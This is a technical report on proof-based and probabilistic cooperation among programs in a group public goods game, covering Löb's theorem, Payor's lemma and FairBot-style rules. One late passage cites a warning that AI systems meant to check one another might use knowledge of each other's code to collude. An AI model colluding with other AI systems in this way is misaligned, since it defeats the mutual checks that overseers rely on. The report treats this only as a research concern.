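The guarantee can vanish. Suppose 100 members all read the same random whole number from 1 to 100, and member i keeps its money when the number is i. Each member contributes 99 per cent of the time and can prove that the others do too, but they never all contribute, because every number makes exactly one member keep its money.

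This matters less in the four-player public goods game, where each contribution changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, so average payoffs depend only on how often each member contributes. Each member ends with 10 + 10q on average, or 19.9 when q is 0.99, however the random numbers are correlated. If an owner's program contributes less often than q, the others keep their money and that owner gets at most 10. The loss is serious in a game where a project fails unless everyone contributes. A hundred members who want to guarantee such a project at least a 0.90 chance of success would have to set q at 0.999.

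### One proof about all the others

Now suppose each member contributes with probability q if it finds a proof that the probability of all the others contributing is at least q. If there are three or more members, q is below 1 and their random numbers are independent, everyone keeps their money, even though this rule looks like the closest match to group FairBot's.

To see why, suppose that member 1 of three finds its proof. By soundness, the probability that members 2 and 3 both contribute is at least q. Each of them must therefore have found its own proof, since a member never contributes without one, and a member that has found its proof contributes with probability exactly q. The probability that both contribute is then q², which is less than q, and this contradicts soundness. So member 1 never finds its proof, and by the same argument neither do the others.

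With n members, the other n − 1 all contribute with probability qⁿ⁻¹. For two players this equals q, the probability each program requires. For three or more it is too low, even when q is 0.999999. At q = 1 the program is an ordinary group FairBot and the whole group contributes, so even the smallest amount of independent randomness takes a group of three or more from full cooperation to none.

Shared randomness solves the problem. Suppose all members find their proofs, read the same random number between 0 and 1, and contribute if it is at most q. Then either all contribute or none do, and the probability that all contribute is q for a group of any size. If it is provable that this probability is at least q, every member finds the proof it needs and the statement is true, so Löb's theorem applies again. The members must also be able to prove that they all read the same number.

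If the members of a group of n have no shared source, a member that contributes with probability q can accept a lower probability, qⁿ⁻¹, that all the others contribute. For q = 0.99, this is 0.91 in a group of ten, which many owners might accept, but 0.37 in a group of a hundred.

### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

The randomising programs still search for proofs, and only their actions are uncertain. An agent could instead assign probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and act when one of these probabilities is high enough. Here p(X) is the probability the agent assigns to X, and B(X), which replaces □X, is the statement that p(X) is above a fixed threshold c, such as 0.9.

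Löb's theorem for B would say that a theory which proves B(X) → X also proves X. No reasonable theory of probability can satisfy this. Let X be 0 = 1. The theory should prove that p(0 = 1) is zero, and therefore that B(0 = 1) is false. It then proves B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because an implication is true when its "if" part is false. The theory would then prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem. PA avoids this contradiction only because it can't prove that 0 = 1 has no proof.

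The proof of Löb's theorem fails in two places when probability above a threshold c replaces provability. Abram Demski described one of them, the failure of distributivity, in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (March 2023). If X → Y and X both have probabilities above c, it follows only that p(Y) > 2c − 1, which is 0.8 when c = 0.9. The Löb proof uses distributivity to show that E is provable. With probabilities, the same step shows only that p(E) > 0.8, but the members need p(E) > 0.9 before they act.

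One could absorb that loss by giving the members a lower threshold than the one in the sentence Ψ. The other broken step is harder to repair. It is the third rule for □, which for probabilities would mean that an agent that believes X also believes that it believes X. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, prove that even the version of this rule for probability 1 contradicts their basic theory. They use a sentence λ that is equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1":

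1. Suppose p(λ) = 1. By the rule, "p(λ) = 1" also has probability 1.
2. "If p(λ) = 1, then λ is false" is provable, so it has probability 1 too.
3. The falsehood of λ therefore has probability 1, which contradicts p(λ) = 1.
4. So λ does not have probability 1. This is what λ says, so λ is now proved and must have probability 1 after all.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports the same kind of problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory. These logics become inconsistent once they contain self-referring sentences.

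Demski notes one advantage of the failure of Löb's theorem: an agent that reasons with probabilities can trust its own judgment, unlike one that reasons in PA. However, the usual argument for cooperation no longer works.

### Payor's lemma survives

Demski asked whether Payor's lemma works for probabilities where Löb's theorem doesn't. The lemma's proof uses distributivity only once, to get from x → (□x → x) to □x → □(□x → x). The first formula is a truth of logic, so this step doesn't require combining uncertain beliefs. Since x implies "if B(x), then x", that conditional is at least as probable as x.

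The proof therefore needs just two assumptions:

- If the theory proves X, it proves p(X) = 1.
- If the theory proves X → Y, it proves p(X) ≤ p(Y).

The second assumption implies that if the theory proves X → Y, it also proves B(X) → B(Y), which Demski calls weak distributivity. The six lines of the original proof then still hold with B in place of □, so if the theory proves B(B(x) → x) → x, it proves x.

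Demski nevertheless headed the post "too good to be true? Please check my math". The doubt was about the assumptions, which are trivially consistent on their own because one can give every statement probability 1. But a proper theory of probability should also give contradictions probability 0 and satisfy p(X) + p(Y) = p(X ∧ Y) + p(X ∨ Y). Demski couldn't show that all four requirements were consistent in a language with sentences such as "this sentence has probability below one half", and only conjectured that some version of the lemma holds in many such theories.

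The four requirements are consistent, because they all hold in a theory that Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb prove consistent. Their paper is about probability, not cooperation, and the connection is this report's own. The theory has a rule that gives every theorem probability 1, and the formula for "and" and "or" is one of its axioms. Another axiom makes p(not X) equal to 1 − p(X), so contradictions get probability 0. They also prove that if X → Y has probability 1, then p(X) ≤ p(Y), which gives the second assumption. The probabilistic lemma is a theorem of their theory.

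### A threshold for each member

Yudhister Kumar had already offered a different answer and a group theorem in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* in November 2023. Three members have thresholds a, b and c, the highest of which is e, and B(E) now means that E has a probability above e. Each member contributes if it gives the statement B(E) → E a probability above its own threshold. With thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, for example, the statement is "if everyone's contributing has a probability above 0.95, then everyone contributes", and the first member contributes if it is more than 60 per cent sure of it.

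The group proof has three lines:

1. If the probability of B(E) → E is above a, above b and above c, then all three members contribute. This combines their rules.
2. B(B(E) → E) → E, because a probability above e is above all three thresholds.
3. E, by the probabilistic version of Payor's lemma.

The argument works for any number of members. Kumar introduces separate probabilities for each member, but line 2 compares the thresholds as if all members had the same probabilities. If member 1 gives a statement probability 0.96, we cannot infer anything about the probability member 2 gives it.

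Critch's technique for members with different theories fixes this problem. Let B(X) mean that every member gives X a probability above that member's own threshold. If the theory proves X, every member gives X probability 1, so B(X) holds. If the theory proves X → Y, every member gives Y at least as high a probability as X, so B(X) → B(Y). The lemma requires only these two properties, and the members no longer have to agree on their probabilities or compute a highest threshold.

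Kumar interprets the theorem as showing that a group cooperates when the evidence for its cooperation exceeds every member's threshold. The theorem establishes a proof of E, so every member ends up with p(E) = 1 and the exact thresholds make no difference. But it assumes that the members' rules are provable, so nobody in the group is uncertain about anyone else.

A reader of Kumar's post considered unreliable members, who contribute only with some probability when their conditions hold. If all three probabilities are above two thirds, the same proof shows that the probability of E is above some w greater than zero. The arithmetic is the same as for the randomising FairBots. Three members at 0.99 give w = 0.97, and n members need individual probabilities above 1 − 1/n for any guarantee. Demski commented that the connection to what the members actually do is looser here, because the theory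 proves only that E has a certain probability. One should expect cooperation only if those probabilities are accurate.

### The caveat of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, Kumar added a note to the post calling its framing "somewhat confused" and saying that readers shouldn't take it literally, but that some of its core intuitions still held. Kumar doesn't identify any wrong step in the note or specify which intuitions still hold.

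Kumar worked in a logic that lets a probability function describe itself. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed this logic, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the first draft. To derive the lemma's assumptions, Kumar used the claim that a statement has probability 1 exactly when the theory proves it. Demski objects in a comment that this claim is false in that logic. Let L be the statement "L has a probability below 1". If L's probability were below 1, the function would assign probability 1 to that fact, and hence to L, which is a contradiction. So L has probability 1. This makes L false, and a sound theory doesn't prove false statements.

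Both of Kumar's derivations rely on the false half of the claim, that any sentence with probability 1 is provable. The post therefore has no valid proof of its central result, that the lemma holds in the 2013 logic. The lemma still follows from Demski's two assumptions, and the three-line group proof still follows from the lemma if the members share their probabilities. The theory of Cieśliński and colleagues now provides a better foundation for both the lemma and the group proof.

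The 2013 logic is an awkward basis for agents. *Reflective Probability Distributions and Standard Models of Arithmetic* proves that the logic's probabilities fit only non-standard models, which obey the axioms of arithmetic but include extra, infinite numbers. Kumar also notes that no computer can calculate these probabilities, but defends them as an idealisation, like the perfectly rational agents of economics.

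### The comparison of November 2025

*Comparing Payor & Löb*, from November 2025, is about which of the two theorems suits uncertain agents. It calls □x belief in x, and □(□x → x) trust, the belief that believing x would be reliable. By Löb's theorem, trust is equivalent to belief. That can't be right for probabilities, because someone can be nearly sure that their opinion about x is accurate while giving x a very low probability.

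Cooperation based on Löb's theorem is also sensitive to proof strength, as in the earlier three-member example. Payor's lemma "looks much more amenable to probabilistic generalization", but this is a hope about future work, not a theorem. In particular, the post seeks a general method for making decisions. With Löb's theorem, an agent can look for provable consequences of each available action and take the action with the best consequence it finds, but Critch's rule works only after somebody has defined what counts as cooperating. The post tries a counterpart to the Löb-based method that uses Payor's lemma, but doesn't find a probabilistic version.

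A short argument, derived here, supports the hope. Let R say that every member follows the group rule from Kumar's theorem, with shared probabilities. The theory proves:

1. B(E) → B(B(E) → E), by weak distributivity.
2. R → (B(B(E) → E) → E), from what R says.
3. R → (B(E) → E), from lines 1 and 2.
4. p(R) ≤ p(B(E) → E), by the second of Demski's assumptions.

Suppose the highest threshold is 0.9 and the members give R a probability of 0.95, perhaps because they have read one another's code but can't verify all of it. By line 4, every member's condition holds. If R is true, everyone contributes without a proof of anyone's rule. Group FairBots in the same position would find no proof and keep their money.

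The members in this example are unsure what the code does. Duclaux and colleagues instead study uncertainty about which code the other player submitted. In their two-player model, each program receives a probability distribution over the possible opposing programs. This distribution can identify the opposing program, as in an ordinary open-source game, or reveal nothing, which returns the players to the original game. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, equilibria could sustain more cooperation when programs had more information. They see this partly as a warning, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another might use such information to collude. Nobody seems to have extended the model to groups.

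### The lost protection against defectors

Kumar's description of the group rule as a formal version of "I will only cooperate if there are no defectors" is wrong for agents with probabilities. Payor's defence of Critch's original rule relied on Löb's theorem, which is not available for these agents.

Suppose three players in the four-player public goods game follow the rule and the fourth always keeps its money. The theory proves from the fourth program's code that E is false, so it proves p(E) = 0 and therefore that B(E) is false. B(E) → E then holds because B(E) is false, and it has probability 1. The three rule-followers contribute and end with 15 each, while the defector ends with 25. Four programs that follow the rule are therefore not a program equilibrium.

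If the members also know their own probabilities, as in the 2013 logic, they contribute regardless of what the others do, unless p(E) equals e. When p(E) is below e, they are certain that B(E) is false, so B(E) → E has probability 1. When p(E) is above e, they are certain that B(E) is true, so B(E) → E has the same probability as E, which is above every threshold. In both cases the rule acts as CooperateBot, which explains why its cooperation survives so much uncertainty.

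To fix this, members could also require B(E), but B(E) already implies B(B(E) → E), so the combined rule is just "contribute if B(E)", the probabilistic counterpart of group FairBot. This rule protects a member to the extent that its probabilities are accurate, but it brings back the puzzle of two self-consistent outcomes. If all members give E a probability near 1, they all contribute, and if they all give it a probability near 0, they all keep their money. Their beliefs are right in both cases. Löb's theorem rules out the second outcome for programs that search for proofs, but the axioms for these agents do not.
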